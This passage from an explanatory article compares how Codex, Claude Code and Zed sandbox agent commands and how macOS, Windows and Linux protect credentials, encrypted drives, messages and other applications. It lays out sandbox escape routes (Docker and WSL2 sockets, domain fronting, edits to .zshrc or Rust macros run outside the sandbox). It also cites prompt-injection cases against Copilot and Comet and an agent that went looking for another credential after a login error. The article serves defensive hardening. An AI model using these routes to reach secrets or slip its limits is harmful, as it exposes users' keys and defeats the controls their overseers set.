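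- Windows Sandbox opens a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. Codex has to work on the user's real files with the tools already installed, and Windows Home doesn't include this feature.
- Integrity levels stop less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files. Codex would have had to mark the user's project as low-trust, and then every low-trust process on the computer could have written to it.

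OpenAI built its own sandbox for Codex from older parts of Windows. Each Windows process carries a token that records its account and privileges, and each file has an access list of the accounts and groups that may use it. Windows identifies these accounts and groups by security identifiers, and a program can make up an identifier that belongs to no real user. Codex makes one called `sandbox-write` and adds it to the project folder's access list.

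Codex then starts commands with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows check each write twice. The first check is whether the account has permission to write, and the second is whether at least one identifier on the token's own list does. That list contains `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone. A command that writes to the project folder passes both checks, but one that tries to change a tax return in Documents passes only the first.

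A folder that Everyone can write to also passes both checks, wherever it is. OpenAI's *Windows* tells users to watch for a warning that lists such folders and to tighten their permissions.

Blocking network access took longer. The first version set environment variables that sent traffic to an address where nothing was listening. Git and most package installers use those variables, but a program that opens its own connection bypasses them. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" and writes that it would not have stopped hostile code.

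Windows Firewall can block connections properly, but it can't apply a rule to a made-up identifier. A rule for Codex's program wouldn't cover the copies of Git and Python that it starts, and a rule for the user's account would also block the user's other programs. Codex therefore runs commands under two separate accounts. The firewall blocks all outgoing connections from one, `CodexSandboxOffline`, and doesn't restrict the other, `CodexSandboxOnline`. Creating the accounts and firewall rules requires an administrator's approval during setup.

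Windows normally stops one account from opening another's home folder, so the separate accounts could also have kept Codex from reading the user's files. But OpenAI wanted Codex to be able to read whatever the user could, so the setup program gives the sandbox accounts permission to read that folder. It leaves out `.ssh`, which holds the keys for signing in to servers, and a few other folders, because SSH rejects keys that other accounts can read.

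Microsoft has since released Execution Containers, which Codex supports, so OpenAI may come to depend less on its own design.

### Why a command can't drop its limits

Commands often start other commands. Installing one software package, for example, can run scripts from dozens of others, and a sandbox would be useless if it didn't restrict those scripts too.

The kernel passes a process's limits on to any process it starts, so a program can't escape them by launching another program. On macOS, the new process gets the same Seatbelt profile as its parent, and on Linux it gets the same namespaces and filters. On both systems, a process can add restrictions for itself and its children but can't remove the ones it inherited. On Windows, the child normally gets a copy of its parent's token. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists Git, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit Codex's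 limits.

Programs that were already running don't inherit the sandbox's restrictions. If a sandboxed command can send a request to one of them, that program acts on it with its own permissions. Docker's background service, for instance, can start a container with access to the whole disk. Anthropic warns that a command effectively has access to the whole system if it can reach this service through its socket, a connection point between programs on the same computer.

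Zed blocks such sockets. Claude Code on Linux blocks them only with an optional seccomp filter, which the user may have to install. The filter is especially important in WSL2, the current version of WSL, because Linux programs there can start Windows programs by sending a request through a socket. Without the filter, a sandboxed command can start a Windows program outside the sandbox.

### An attempt to read a credentials file

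Suppose an agent is uploading invoices to a company's Amazon storage and gets a login error. Like the agent in Anthropic's incident log, it looks for another key, and runs `cat ~/.aws/credentials`.

If bubblewrap started from an empty filesystem and nobody added the `.aws` folder, the agent's attempt to read a key from it fails with "No such file or directory". The agent can't tell from this whether the user has a key.

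If the file is visible to the command but a rule forbids reading it, the command fails with an error such as "Operation not permitted" on a Mac. The agent still doesn't get the key, but it can tell from the error that a restriction stopped the command. Claude Code may then ask to run the same command outside the sandbox.

If the sandbox allows reading by default, the command prints the key, and the harness sends it to the model's server with the next request. Blocking the command's network access doesn't prevent this, because the harness runs outside the sandbox and has its own connection. Claude Code's default settings allow this read even with the sandbox on. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* named this file as one that commands could read. The October version adds that Claude Code has no built-in list of forbidden credential files.

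A user can restrict access to a file in either the sandbox settings or the permission settings. A `denyRead` entry in the sandbox settings stops commands such as `cat` from reading the file, but not Claude's Read tool, which runs outside the sandbox. A Read deny rule in the permission settings blocks both, because the harness applies it to the Read tool and also adds it to the sandbox.

Claude Code can also show commands a fake key in place of the real one. On Linux, running `cat` on the key file prints a placeholder, and the proxy puts the real key into requests to approved sites, much as Docker's proxy does. On a Mac, Claude Code can't do this for files, so it blocks the file, and any tool that needs the key stops working. The user has to set up masking for each file. If the user gives a pattern for the secret part of a file and the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the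 real file readable by default.

### What the products allow by default

Codex's sandbox is on by default, while Claude Code users have to turn theirs on. Once a sandbox is running, the three products have much the same default settings.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The whole computer, except certain folders | Almost anywhere | Most of the disk |
| Writing | The project folder, folders the user has added and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders | Open project folders and a temporary folder |
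| Read-only inside the project | Claude's settings, shell startup files, parts of `.git` and others | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | `.git` |
| Network | No sites until the user or an automatic reviewer approves them | Off | Off until the user approves it |
| Date of documentation | October 2026 | June and July 2026 | August 2026 |

All three restrict writing far more than reading. Restricting writes helps prevent accidents, since an agent can't delete a folder that it can't write to. It is also easier to set up than restricting reads, because most programs write to a few places but read libraries and settings from all over the disk. If a sandbox hides one of those files, the program fails, often with an error that doesn't explain why.

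Reading a secret is enough to do harm, though, because a thief who copies an Amazon key doesn't need to change anything on the computer. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer stricter settings that an ordinary user could adopt. Codex can block access to the entire disk except the project and a minimal set of system paths that common tools need. Claude Code can block reading in home folders and on attached drives, except in the folders the agent is working in. A user who keeps keys on the computer should turn on one of these settings before letting an agent run commands without prompts.

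Claude Code asks the user about each new site, but in Codex, turning on network access for commands lets them reach the whole internet unless the user adds a list of sites. Codex's web search doesn't depend on this setting, and by default it uses pages that OpenAI has already stored.

### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic says that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, a command that can read an SSH key can send it to anyone. Without file limits, a command could add a line to `.zshrc`, a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal on a Mac. That line would then run outside the sandbox with full network access.

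Claude Code lets the user turn off the file limits and keep the network limits. Anthropic recommends this only for work the user trusts not to widen its own access by changing Claude Code's settings. With the file limits on, the sandbox protects those settings even inside folders the agent is allowed to write to, and no permission rule can remove this protection. This protection would stop a sandboxed command from carrying out an attack like the one on Amp's settings file.

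The network limits also stop the leak through `ping` that Claude Code once had, because a sandboxed `ping` can't send anything out. If another program sends the proxy a domain name with a key hidden in it, the proxy checks the name against the approved sites before looking it up.

An approved site can still receive stolen data. Anyone can post on GitHub, so if a user approves `github.com`, a misled agent could post a key there. The proxy checks the site's name, but by default it doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect what the command sends. It also relies on the name that the command gives. Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox might use domain fronting, in which a program gives the name of an approved site but reaches a different one through the same hosting service. Neither method can expose a key that the command was never able to read.

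These limits also break legitimate programs. A database program that ignores the proxy settings can't connect to its server, even if the user has approved the server's address. Git can't sign in to a server with an SSH key from inside Claude Code's sandbox on a Mac. Anthropic often suggests running such programs outside the sandbox, which removes both the file and network limits. When a program only needs one more folder or site, adding that folder or site to the allowed list is much safer.

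### What runs outside the sandbox

The agent's shell commands run inside these sandboxes, but many of its other tools don't. In Claude Code, the tools that read and edit files and fetch web pages run outside the sandbox, under permission rules that the harness enforces. MCP servers (add-on programs that give an agent more tools) and hooks (scripts the user has set to run at certain points) also run outside it. Local MCP servers and hooks have the user's full access, so a bug in one of them can expose a file that the sandbox keeps from shell commands.

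Codex has similar gaps. Its permission profiles don't cover connectors to online services, MCP servers, the browser or control of the screen. These have their own controls. Zed's sandbox covers only the terminal and the tool that fetches web pages, and it doesn't apply to other companies' agents running inside Zed.

An agent can also leave code in the project for an unsandboxed program to run. Zed's documentation describes an agent that adds a macro to a project written in the Rust programming language. A macro is code that runs while a program is being built, and the editor's Rust helper runs it automatically, outside the sandbox, to check the project's code. The agent doesn't have to write anything outside the project folder.

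Users can close most of these gaps in Claude Code by confining the whole program instead of only its commands. Anthropic's sandbox runtime does this with the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits, which then also apply to the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. The user has to let Claude Code connect to Anthropic's servers and write to some of its own settings folder. Anthropic still calls the runtime a research preview. A virtual machine or container also confines everything that runs inside it.

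When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. With manual approval the user sees a prompt, and in auto mode the reviewing model decides. But if the user has a rule that allows the command, such as one for everything that starts with `curl`, Claude Code runs it outside the sandbox without asking. Many people who write such rules probably want fewer prompts and don't realise that a rule can also let a command out of the sandbox. The strict sandbox mode setting turns these retries off.

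### When the sandbox can't start

A missing package or an unsupported system can stop a sandbox from starting. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without one, as it always does on Windows outside WSL2. An administrator or user can make it refuse to start instead. On Linux, Zed may also run the command without a sandbox, and it puts a warning in the tool's output.

Codex is stricter. On a Mac, it refuses to run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen limits. On Linux, it uses its own helper program if bubblewrap is missing, and warns the user at startup if that helper can't work either. On Windows, if it can't create the separate accounts, it falls back to a weaker sandbox that still limits file writes but relies on the environment variables that Wiesen considered too easy to get around.

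Such failures are common on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Since 2023, Ubuntu has restricted the namespaces that bubblewrap needs, because attackers had often misused them. Anthropic and Zed tell users to exempt only bubblewrap from the restriction. OpenAI's June 2026 instructions give a command that lifts it for every program on the computer, which removes more protection than running one sandbox justifies.

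An agent that refuses to run without a sandbox follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, and the user soon finds out that something is wrong. If the agent carries on without one, everything appears to work. Anthropic suggests checking the sandbox by asking Claude to run a few test commands, including one that tries to create a file in the home folder. Claude has to run them because commands the user types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox and would succeed whether or not it works.

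### The Mac's own privacy controls

macOS has privacy checks that apply whether or not the agent has a sandbox. A program needs the user's permission before it can open the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folders, or files on an external drive. Full Disk Access removes the need for most of these separate permissions and adds more sensitive data, such as Mail, Messages, Safari's data and Time Machine backups. It doesn't give a program administrator rights.

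macOS gives these permissions to applications, not to the commands they run. When a user opens Terminal and starts an agent there, macOS generally treats the agent's requests as Terminal's. If Terminal may open Documents, so may the agent, and no new prompt appears. A user may have given Terminal Full Disk Access years ago to make a backup script work. An agent started from Terminal today could then read that user's messages, although nobody ever gave the agent that permission.

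The same agent can therefore reach different files depending on which application the user starts it from. It can't read the messages if the user starts it from a code editor without Full Disk Access. A simple precaution is to run agents only in a terminal application that never gets Full Disk Access, and to use another terminal for backups and repairs.

A command can open a file only if both the privacy checks and Seatbelt allow it. On a Mac, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can therefore read only what macOS lets the launching application read, even though Anthropic describes the sandbox as able to read nearly the whole computer. Full Disk Access doesn't override a Seatbelt rule, so a user who has to give Terminal that access can still block the agent's commands from reading the Mail folder.

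Neither check protects a file that nobody has listed. Apple's privacy checks have traditionally covered the user's documents and the data of particular applications, but not hidden folders such as `.aws`. On a Mac where that is still the case, `cat ~/.aws/credentials` would print the Amazon key even if the user refused every permission request and left Full Disk Access off, unless the user had also set the sandbox to block that file.

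## Can an agent be kept out of password stores and encrypted data?

A credential store encrypts its passwords, whereas the Amazon key in `~/.aws/credentials` is plain text. A program that copies the store's file without the encryption key can't read the passwords. Disk encryption protects whole drives in the same way.

Encryption protects data only until the user unlocks the credential store or the drive. Once a drive is unlocked, any program with permission to open a file can read it, including an agent. Credential stores are more selective about which programs can get decrypted data, though some are probably less selective than their users assume.

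### One encrypted drive in three states

FileVault on macOS, BitLocker on Windows, and LUKS, the usual system on Linux, each encrypt a volume, which is a disk or part of one. Suppose Ana keeps her tax returns and passport scans on an encrypted external drive called Archive.

When Ana's Mac is off, a thief who takes its drive can't read the data. The drive contains the key, but only in a form that Ana's password can decrypt. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* states that without a login or a recovery key, the data on a Mac's built-in disk stays encrypted "even if the physical storage device is removed and connected to another computer".

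Ana plugs in Archive, an encrypted drive, without unlocking it, then starts an agent to tidy her Downloads folder. The agent can detect the locked drive but can't read its files, even with administrator rights, because the key isn't in the computer's memory.

At ten, Ana types the drive's password to check last year's tax return. macOS uses the password to recover the key, keeps it in memory, and decrypts each piece of data as programs read it. The agent, which has been running for an hour, doesn't need the password. If Ana gave her terminal application permission last year to open removable drives, the agent can open the tax return like any other file.

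At eleven she ejects the drive, which locks it again. The agent can't open anything more on it, but whatever the agent has already read is in the conversation and has gone to the model's server.

| State of the drive | Where the usable key is | What a thief gets | What a local agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer off | Nowhere | Scrambled data | Nothing, since no agent is running |
| Computer on, drive locked | Nowhere | Scrambled data | The fact that the drive exists |
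| Computer on, drive unlocked | In the computer's memory | Scrambled data if he unplugs the drive; possibly everything if he takes the running computer too | Every file its permissions cover |

A computer's main disk is always unlocked while an agent is running, because the operating system has to unlock it before anything can start. Encrypting the main disk with FileVault, BitLocker or LUKS is therefore a good defence against theft, but it gives no protection against a local agent.

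macOS offers to remember the password for an extra encrypted drive, and BitLocker can unlock additional drives automatically. Either option leaves the drive open whenever it is connected. A user who wants to keep an agent out of a few files can put them on a separate encrypted volume, leave these options off, and lock the volume after each use.

A recovery key can also unlock an encrypted disk. According to Gadget Pilipinas' *Apple Bolsters Mac Security with Silicon, Memory Protections, and macOS 26.4 Enhancements*, Apple has moved FileVault recovery keys into its end-to-end encrypted Passwords app, so Apple no longer holds them. This is better for privacy, but it puts the key in a credential store on the same computer. An agent that got into that store could pass the key to somebody who later steals the laptop.

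### What each credential store gives another program

A credential store can also be locked or open. While it is locked, an agent can do little except copy encrypted data and perhaps try to guess a weak password. The differences between stores appear once they are open.

| Store | What usually opens it | What another program under the same account can get while it is open |
|---|---|---|
| macOS Keychain | Signing in to the Mac | Items whose access rules include that program; for others, macOS asks the user |
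| Windows DPAPI and Credential Manager | Signing in to Windows | Most of what applications have saved for that user, without a prompt |
| Linux Secret Service | Usually signing in to the desktop | Normally every item, without a prompt |
| Browser's saved passwords | Depends on the browser and system | From nothing to every password |
| Separate password manager | Its own password or a fingerprint | Nothing directly, but possibly a lot by operating the manager or tampering with it |
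| Passkey or other key held in hardware | A fingerprint, PIN or touch | A signature, if the user confirms it; never the key |

Three of these usually open when the user signs in, and locking the screen doesn't normally close them. An agent running overnight while the screen is locked may have the same access to them as during the day.

**The macOS Keychain** checks which program is requesting an item. Microsoft's *macOS Platform APIs*, a guide for developers of a background agent called Entrabot, describes the Keychain as an encrypted database with per-process access control. macOS identifies the program by its code signature and checks it against the item's access rules. If the rules don't cover the program, macOS shows a prompt that usually requires the login password. In that case, an agent that controls the mouse can't get past the prompt just by clicking Allow.

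A developer can add a further condition, such as Touch ID or a passcode, to a single item. The strictest version accepts only the fingerprints enrolled when the developer's program saved the item, so a fingerprint added later won't work.

The access rules depend on the program's identity, regardless of its use. If a script saves a token through a general-purpose command-line tool, the rule may let that tool read the token, and an agent can run it too. Developers avoid this by saving secrets from an application with its own signature.

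Apple's App Sandbox, an optional set of limits for Mac applications, is stricter because a sandboxed application can access only its own Keychain items. Microsoft's guide recommends against using it for Entrabot because the agent often needs to read project files and settings all over the disk. That is probably right for the product, but it leaves an existing protection unused.

**On Windows**, most applications protect their secrets with the Data Protection API (DPAPI), which encrypts data with a key tied to the user's account. Windows normally decrypts the data for any program running under that account, without checking which program saved it. Credential Manager, where Windows keeps saved logins, reserves some passwords for Windows' own sign-in system, but other programs under the account can read the entries that ordinary applications save.

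DPAPI protects a user's data from other users and from anyone who copies the disk, but it wasn't designed to protect that data from the user's own programs. Running the agent under a separate account therefore adds more protection on Windows than on a Mac. For example, Windows shouldn't decrypt the user's DPAPI data for the separate accounts in Codex's sandbox, even though those accounts can read most of the user's files.

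**On Linux**, the Secret Service is a common interface to password stores such as GNOME Keyring. Once the user's collection of secrets is unlocked, any program that can send requests to the service can normally read all of it. These requests go through a socket, so a sandbox that blocks sockets, as Zed's does, should stop sandboxed commands from reading the passwords. In Claude Code, this protection would depend on the optional filter.

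**Browsers** mostly rely on these systems to protect the key to their saved passwords, so they share the systems' strengths and weaknesses. Chrome on a Mac keeps its key in the Keychain. On Windows, Chrome relied on DPAPI alone until 2024, when Google began adding a check on which program is requesting the key. Firefox keeps its key in the same folder as the passwords, so a program that can read the folder can decrypt them unless the user has set a primary password.

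**A separate password manager** has its own password and doesn't have to unlock when the user signs in. It can also lock itself after a few minutes, which gives an agent less time. While it is unlocked, its protection depends on how well it can identify the programs that connect to it. 1Password for Mac keeps a list of trusted browsers, and 1Password's *Updated to 8.11.16 on Mac* announced that users could add ChatGPT Atlas to it. This check can confirm that the browser is Atlas but not whether the user or Atlas's agent is operating it, which was the weakness in the attack on Comet.

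**A key held in hardware** never leaves its chip, whether the chip is inside the computer or on a small USB device. The chip produces the signature itself, so even an agent with full control of the account can't copy the key. Some passkeys are stored this way, but many people sync theirs between devices through Apple, Google or a password manager, and those keys are only as safe as the store that syncs them.

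Apple says companies can already distribute hardware-bound identities to applications on managed Macs running macOS 27. For most people, the practical step is to protect their email account and password manager with a hardware key, because those two give access to nearly all their other accounts.

### Tokens and cookies outside the vault

Securing a password vault doesn't protect secrets stored elsewhere. Suppose Ana has 150 logins in a locked password manager. She is also signed in to 30 websites in Chrome and has four access keys in configuration files. An agent that can read her home folder but can't open the vault can still read the four keys. If it can also decrypt Chrome's cookies, it can use her accounts on those 30 websites.

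Session cookies and access keys can be more useful to a thief than passwords. A thief who signs in with a stolen password may still have to pass a second check, such as entering a code sent to the account owner's phone. A session cookie shows that the owner has already passed that check. Access keys are made for programs that run unattended, so they often require no second check.

An agent is also more likely to come across credentials stored in configuration files. It has little reason to open a password manager during ordinary work, but it routinely reads configuration files to find out how a project is set up. The agent in Anthropic's incident log looked in those files for another token.

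Programmers keep tokens in these files because many tools, such as overnight backups, have to run when nobody is there to scan a fingerprint. In Microsoft's guide, Entrabot instead keeps its tokens and private key in the macOS Keychain, where it can read them unattended but most other programs can't.

Even then, the protection ends when a program takes the secret out. The guide also shows how a script can copy a token from the Keychain into an environment variable. If the script then starts an agent, the agent has the token without needing to access the Keychain.

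Moving tokens into a credential store is worthwhile but takes a lot of work for anyone with years of old configuration files. Blocking the agent's commands from reading those files takes a few minutes. Replacing permanent keys with ones that expire after an hour also helps, because a key that turns up in an old conversation will no longer work.

Browser cookies need a different defence because the browser has to use them constantly. The operating system can block all other programs from opening the browser's folder, and Apple has started to do this.

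### The folders that macOS 27 protects

Apple released macOS 27, called Golden Gate, on 14 September 2026. It contains two new restrictions on reading other applications' data.

One macOS protection covers containers, the private folders that macOS gives to sandboxed applications and to groups of applications from one developer. Starting with macOS 15, when a program tried to open another developer's group container, macOS asked the user whether to allow it. macOS 27 denies access without asking. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* explains that the user can still permit access in the Privacy & Security settings, and that applications from the same developer can still share data.

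The other restriction covers applications that keep their data in an ordinary folder, where any program could previously read it. The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026) describes a file that Apple distributed in August with an update to XProtect, the malware protection built into macOS. The file lists eight applications:

- the chat program Discord;
- the browsers Chrome, Brave, Edge and Firefox;
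- the cryptocurrency wallets Ledger Live, Exodus and Wasabi.

For each application, the file lists the location of the data folder and the code signatures of the programs that may open it. Apple hasn't explained the file, but its release notes say that XProtect may now restrict access to data that malicious programs commonly target. Such programs had been stealing data from these applications. Earlier versions of XProtect watched for programs opening browsers' folders and reported them to Apple but didn't stop them, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026).

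Apple designed this protection to stop malware, but it also applies to an agent's shell commands. It kept Terminal out of Firefox's folder but not out of the folder of MacPass, a password manager. Apple can update the list of protected applications through XProtect, according to *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, but the August file didn't include MacPass or any other password manager.

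This gap is smaller than it seems, because MacPass encrypts its password database with a password that the user types in, so an agent that copies the database gets scrambled data. Firefox's folder needed the protection more, because an agent could use its session cookies as they are, along with the saved passwords if the user hasn't set a primary password. The other restriction also protects a password manager that keeps its data in a container, even if the manager isn't on the list.

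Like any blocklist, this one covers only the apps on it, so a less common browser or a small email program isn't protected until Apple adds it. The Eclectic Light Company expects the list to grow. It also points out that macOS 27 doesn't run on Macs with Intel processors, so their owners probably won't get this protection.

Denying access without a prompt suits agents well because people so often approve prompts. Such a block also seems hard to bypass by accident. In *Accessing preferences in another app's sandbox*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer testing a beta version reported that macOS blocked an installer from changing a screen saver's settings, and blocked Terminal too, even with administrator rights. An Apple engineer replied that he didn't think there was any reasonable way to make the change.

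But silent blocking can also mislead, because a program may receive only an error that looks like a missing file. A user whose agent reports that Firefox's data doesn't exist may look for a fix and end up giving the terminal Full Disk Access, which exposes far more than that one folder.

The user can also grant access without realizing it. macOS treats picking a file in the Open dialog or dragging it onto an application as permission. For a protected folder, it records the permission on the folder itself. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) notes that such permissions take precedence over the Privacy & Security settings and don't appear there. Apple's new protection uses the same kind of record, so a user who drags Firefox's folder into a terminal window to repair something may leave the folder open to an agent that runs there later.

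Apple has also closed off a way for programs to give themselves more permissions. A program with Full Disk Access could once change the database where macOS records the privacy permissions that the user has granted. macOS 27 moves the user's database, and a developer reports in *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27* that an application with Full Disk Access could no longer even read it.

None of this restricts an agent that works inside the browser, since it can use the sessions without opening the folder.

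### Encrypted messages on an open screen

Signal, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage use end-to-end encryption. The sender's device encrypts each message and only the recipient's device has the key to decrypt it, so neither the company that carries the message nor anyone who intercepts it can read it.

An application has to decrypt an encrypted message and display it so that the recipient can read it. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* (2025) points out that Signal will always show the user's messages when it is open, so encryption can't protect them from somebody who captures the screen. An agent with screen control can therefore read the messages whenever Signal is visible. On a Mac, an agent with Full Disk Access can read iMessages without using the screen.

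If one of six friends in a group chat lets an agent read it, the other five have no say in the decision, and their messages may go to the company that runs the model.

Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, argued at the South by Southwest conference in March 2025 that an agent asked to find a concert, buy tickets and tell the user's friends would need access to the browser, a payment card, the calendar and the messaging application. She said it would need nearly full control of the system to combine them, and would probably send the data to a cloud server for processing. In her view, this removes the separation between applications and the operating system that private messaging depends on.

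Assistants built into the operating system make the objection more pressing. Apple's Siri AI, introduced with macOS 27, can find things in the user's messages, mail and photos and act across applications, according to the release notes published by 9to5Mac. People who have never heard of Claude Code or Codex may use it.

### Green's objection and Apple's answer

Apple's answer focuses on how it handles data in the cloud. When a device can't handle a request, Siri AI sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Apple says that these servers don't keep the data after processing it and that outside researchers can inspect the system. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American (*Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*) that few consumers can check such claims, but that publishing the details at least lets others do so.

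Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, accepts most of this. The day after Apple announced the new Siri in June 2026, he wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the design was probably good enough to keep Apple and Google from reading users' data. But he objects that it protects only the step in which the model processes the data, and a useful assistant has to do more than that.

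In his example, an assistant is planning a business dinner for six. It reads the user's messages to find out when people are free and learns that one guest, Mike, is allergic to Szechuan pepper. To find a restaurant, it sends some of what it knows to a search engine. A careful assistant would send only the date, the size of the party and the allergy, but a careless one might send thirty facts about the guests to get better results. The same messages may reveal that Mike is having an affair. Whether that stays private depends on the assistant's judgement, since the assistant could disclose it even if the encryption works.

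Green also worries about strangers, because an assistant that reads incoming mail and can send messages is open to prompt injection. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could plant instructions in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product with strong corporate security. Copilot followed the instructions later, when the user asked about something else, and leaked data through an image that the software loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it.

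Green's final concern is that governments could require an assistant that sees everything to report crimes, or anything else a law specified. The change might take little more than a new instruction in the assistant's prompt. Green writes that the purpose of cryptography has been to replace "I promise not to look" with "I can't". Users of an assistant with broad access must again rely on a promise.

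A reader replied under the post that Green had misunderstood the design. According to the reader, Siri AI coordinates requests on the device, answers general questions from an index that Apple maintains, and has no direct access to the public internet. The reader gave no sources and was waiting for Apple to publish the details. If this is right, it largely answers the point about the search engine, but not the one about strangers. In Apple's own demonstration, Siri searched old messages and prepared an invitation to a group chat, and an assistant that can send messages could include the wrong information in them.

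Apple seems to agree that this kind of access is dangerous when other companies have it. It withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the European Union, arguing that EU competition law would force it to give rival assistants the same deep access to users' data. Apple says its own architecture keeps the risks under control, but when it made that argument in June, no independent researcher had tested the new Siri in ordinary use.

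Microsoft puts more emphasis on user control. When it presented its plans for the Copilot assistant in April 2025, it said users could choose which types of information Copilot remembers, or opt out entirely. Privacy International quotes this and adds that it hopes Microsoft has remembered Recall.

### Windows Recall and its exclusions

Recall is a Windows feature that takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so the user can later search for anything that was on it. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 and said the pictures would be encrypted and stay on the computer. Recall isn't an agent, but it raised the same question of what software that sees the whole screen should leave out.

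The first version of Recall left out little besides private browsing in Microsoft's Edge browser and copy-protected video. It didn't hide passwords that a website displayed unmasked, and Microsoft planned to have it on by default. One critic quoted in Schneier on Security's *Personal AI Assistants and Privacy* called the recording "default allow", since Recall captured everything except the items on a list. The same critic pointed out that encrypting the screenshots wouldn't help much if any program could search them under the user's own login, which is the same problem as with an unlocked drive.

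After the protests, Microsoft withdrew the feature and rebuilt it. Recall is now off until the user turns it on. Windows keeps the encryption keys in a protected area that ordinary programs can't read, and the user has to confirm their identity to search the pictures. Recall skips private browsing in other supported browsers too, and lets the user exclude particular applications and websites. It also tries to filter out passwords, identity numbers and payment cards.

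The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who had found many of the original faults, tested the new version of Recall in April 2025. He confirmed that the encryption had improved, but the filter for sensitive data missed things and excluding an application didn't always work. Recall still saved messages that the sender had set to disappear, along with video and chat from online meetings. Setting it up required a fingerprint or face scan, but afterwards a PIN was enough to open everything.

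The two parts of the redesign had different results because they address different problems. Keeping a key away from other programs is a well-understood problem, and Microsoft could fix it with hardware and encryption. The other problem is recognizing what on a screen is private. Software may miss a card number in an unusual layout or a confession in a chat window if they don't resemble anything on its list. An agent that works from screenshots has this second problem, and it can't skip the screenshot when it needs to know where to click.

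In May 2025, Signal changed its Windows application to keep its window out of Microsoft's Recall. It marked the window as copy-protected, using the setting that video services use to stop people from recording films. This also keeps the window out of ordinary screenshots. Signal warned that the change could interfere with screen readers and magnifiers, which some of its users depend on, and included a switch to turn it off. It blamed Microsoft for not giving developers a way to exclude only Recall.

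## Can an agent be kept out of other running applications?

Signal can keep its window out of screenshots on Windows, but most applications don't try to hide from other programs. Operating systems also differ in how well they separate programs that run under the same account. macOS asks the user before letting one application watch or operate others, Windows mostly allows it without asking, and on Linux it depends on the display system.

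Even on a Mac, permission to control the screen has been granted to the agent's application as a whole, not separately for each application it controls. An agent allowed to operate the calculator could therefore also operate the password manager, and only its harness could restrict it to the calculator. Apple started to change this in November 2026.

### Four kinds of access

Suppose Ana has an accounting program open, and an agent needs the total of last month's invoices. The agent could take a screenshot of the window and read the number. It could use the program's menus to open the right report. If the developer has provided a scripted command for getting the total, it could send that. Or it could read the number directly from the program's memory.

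Each kind of access needs its own protection, and the three operating systems protect different ones.

| Kind of access | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing a window | The user has to grant Screen Recording | No permission needed, though an application can hide its own windows | X11: no permission needed. Wayland: the desktop usually asks the user what to share |
| Operating its controls | The user has to grant Accessibility | Allowed, unless the other program runs at a higher integrity level | X11: allowed. Wayland: mostly blocked, apart from the accessibility interface |
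| Sending scripted commands | The user has to grant Automation for each application the program controls | Usually allowed | Usually allowed |
| Reading memory | Blocked for most modern applications | Allowed, except for protected processes and those at a higher integrity level | Many versions allow it only for programs that the reader itself started |

The table describes ordinary programs running under one account. An administrator can bypass some of these limits, which is one reason not to give an agent an administrator's password.

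### Permissions on macOS

Apple requires the user's permission for accessibility and automation so that programs can't use them to get round other protections. Otherwise, a program that couldn't open the user's contacts file could open the Contacts application and read the contacts there. The risk remains once the user agrees, and Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* warns that an application with accessibility permission also gets access to "your contacts, calendar, and other information".

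The Accessibility permission lets an agent read other applications as well as click in them. Screen readers use it to get the text of a window and read it aloud. ChatGPT's Mac application uses it to read code editors and terminals, and OpenAI says that it includes the last 200 lines of each open terminal pane, far more than fits in most windows. Refusing an agent Screen Recording therefore doesn't stop it from reading other applications if it has Accessibility.

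macOS treats the keyboard separately. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) lists Input Monitoring, which covers the mouse, trackpad and keyboard, as a permission of its own. macOS also lets an application hide what the user types into a password field from programs that monitor the keyboard.

Automation lets one application use another's features through scripted commands. It is narrower than Accessibility because it covers specific applications, as Make Tech Easier's *What Do macOS Security and Privacy Permissions Protect You From?* explains. If a script in Terminal sends a command to Mail, macOS asks whether Terminal may control Mail, and allowing this doesn't let Terminal control Notes. But the permission doesn't distinguish between commands, so a script allowed to count unread messages in Mail can also read them all and send new ones.

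macOS protects memory without asking the user. Apple expects developers who distribute applications outside its store to turn on the hardened runtime, a set of protections that stops other programs from reading or changing an application's memory. Developers usually leave this protection off in test versions, so that they can look for faults. A coding agent can therefore inspect the application it is building but not the user's browser.

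### Integrity levels on Windows

Windows gives every process an integrity level based on how much the system trusts it. Most applications run at medium. Programs the user starts as an administrator run at high, and the parts of a browser that handle web pages run at low. A process can't send clicks or keystrokes to the windows of a higher-level process or read its memory.

This rule protects Windows from programs but does little to protect ordinary programs from each other. An agent, a browser and a password manager normally all run at medium integrity, so Windows permissions let the agent's process take screenshots of the other two, operate them and read their memory, though the computer's malware scanner might intervene. This is why 1Password warns that code running under the user's account could interfere with its protections.

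Protected processes are an exception. Windows blocks other programs from accessing their memory, even programs run by an administrator. Microsoft reserves this status for parts of Windows, antivirus products and a few others, so the developer of a password manager can't simply turn it on.

Windows also protects its requests for administrator rights by showing them, by default, on a secure desktop, a separate screen that ordinary programs can't see or click on. *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026) lists these requests among what Codex's screen control can't handle. OpenAI also forbids Codex from approving them.

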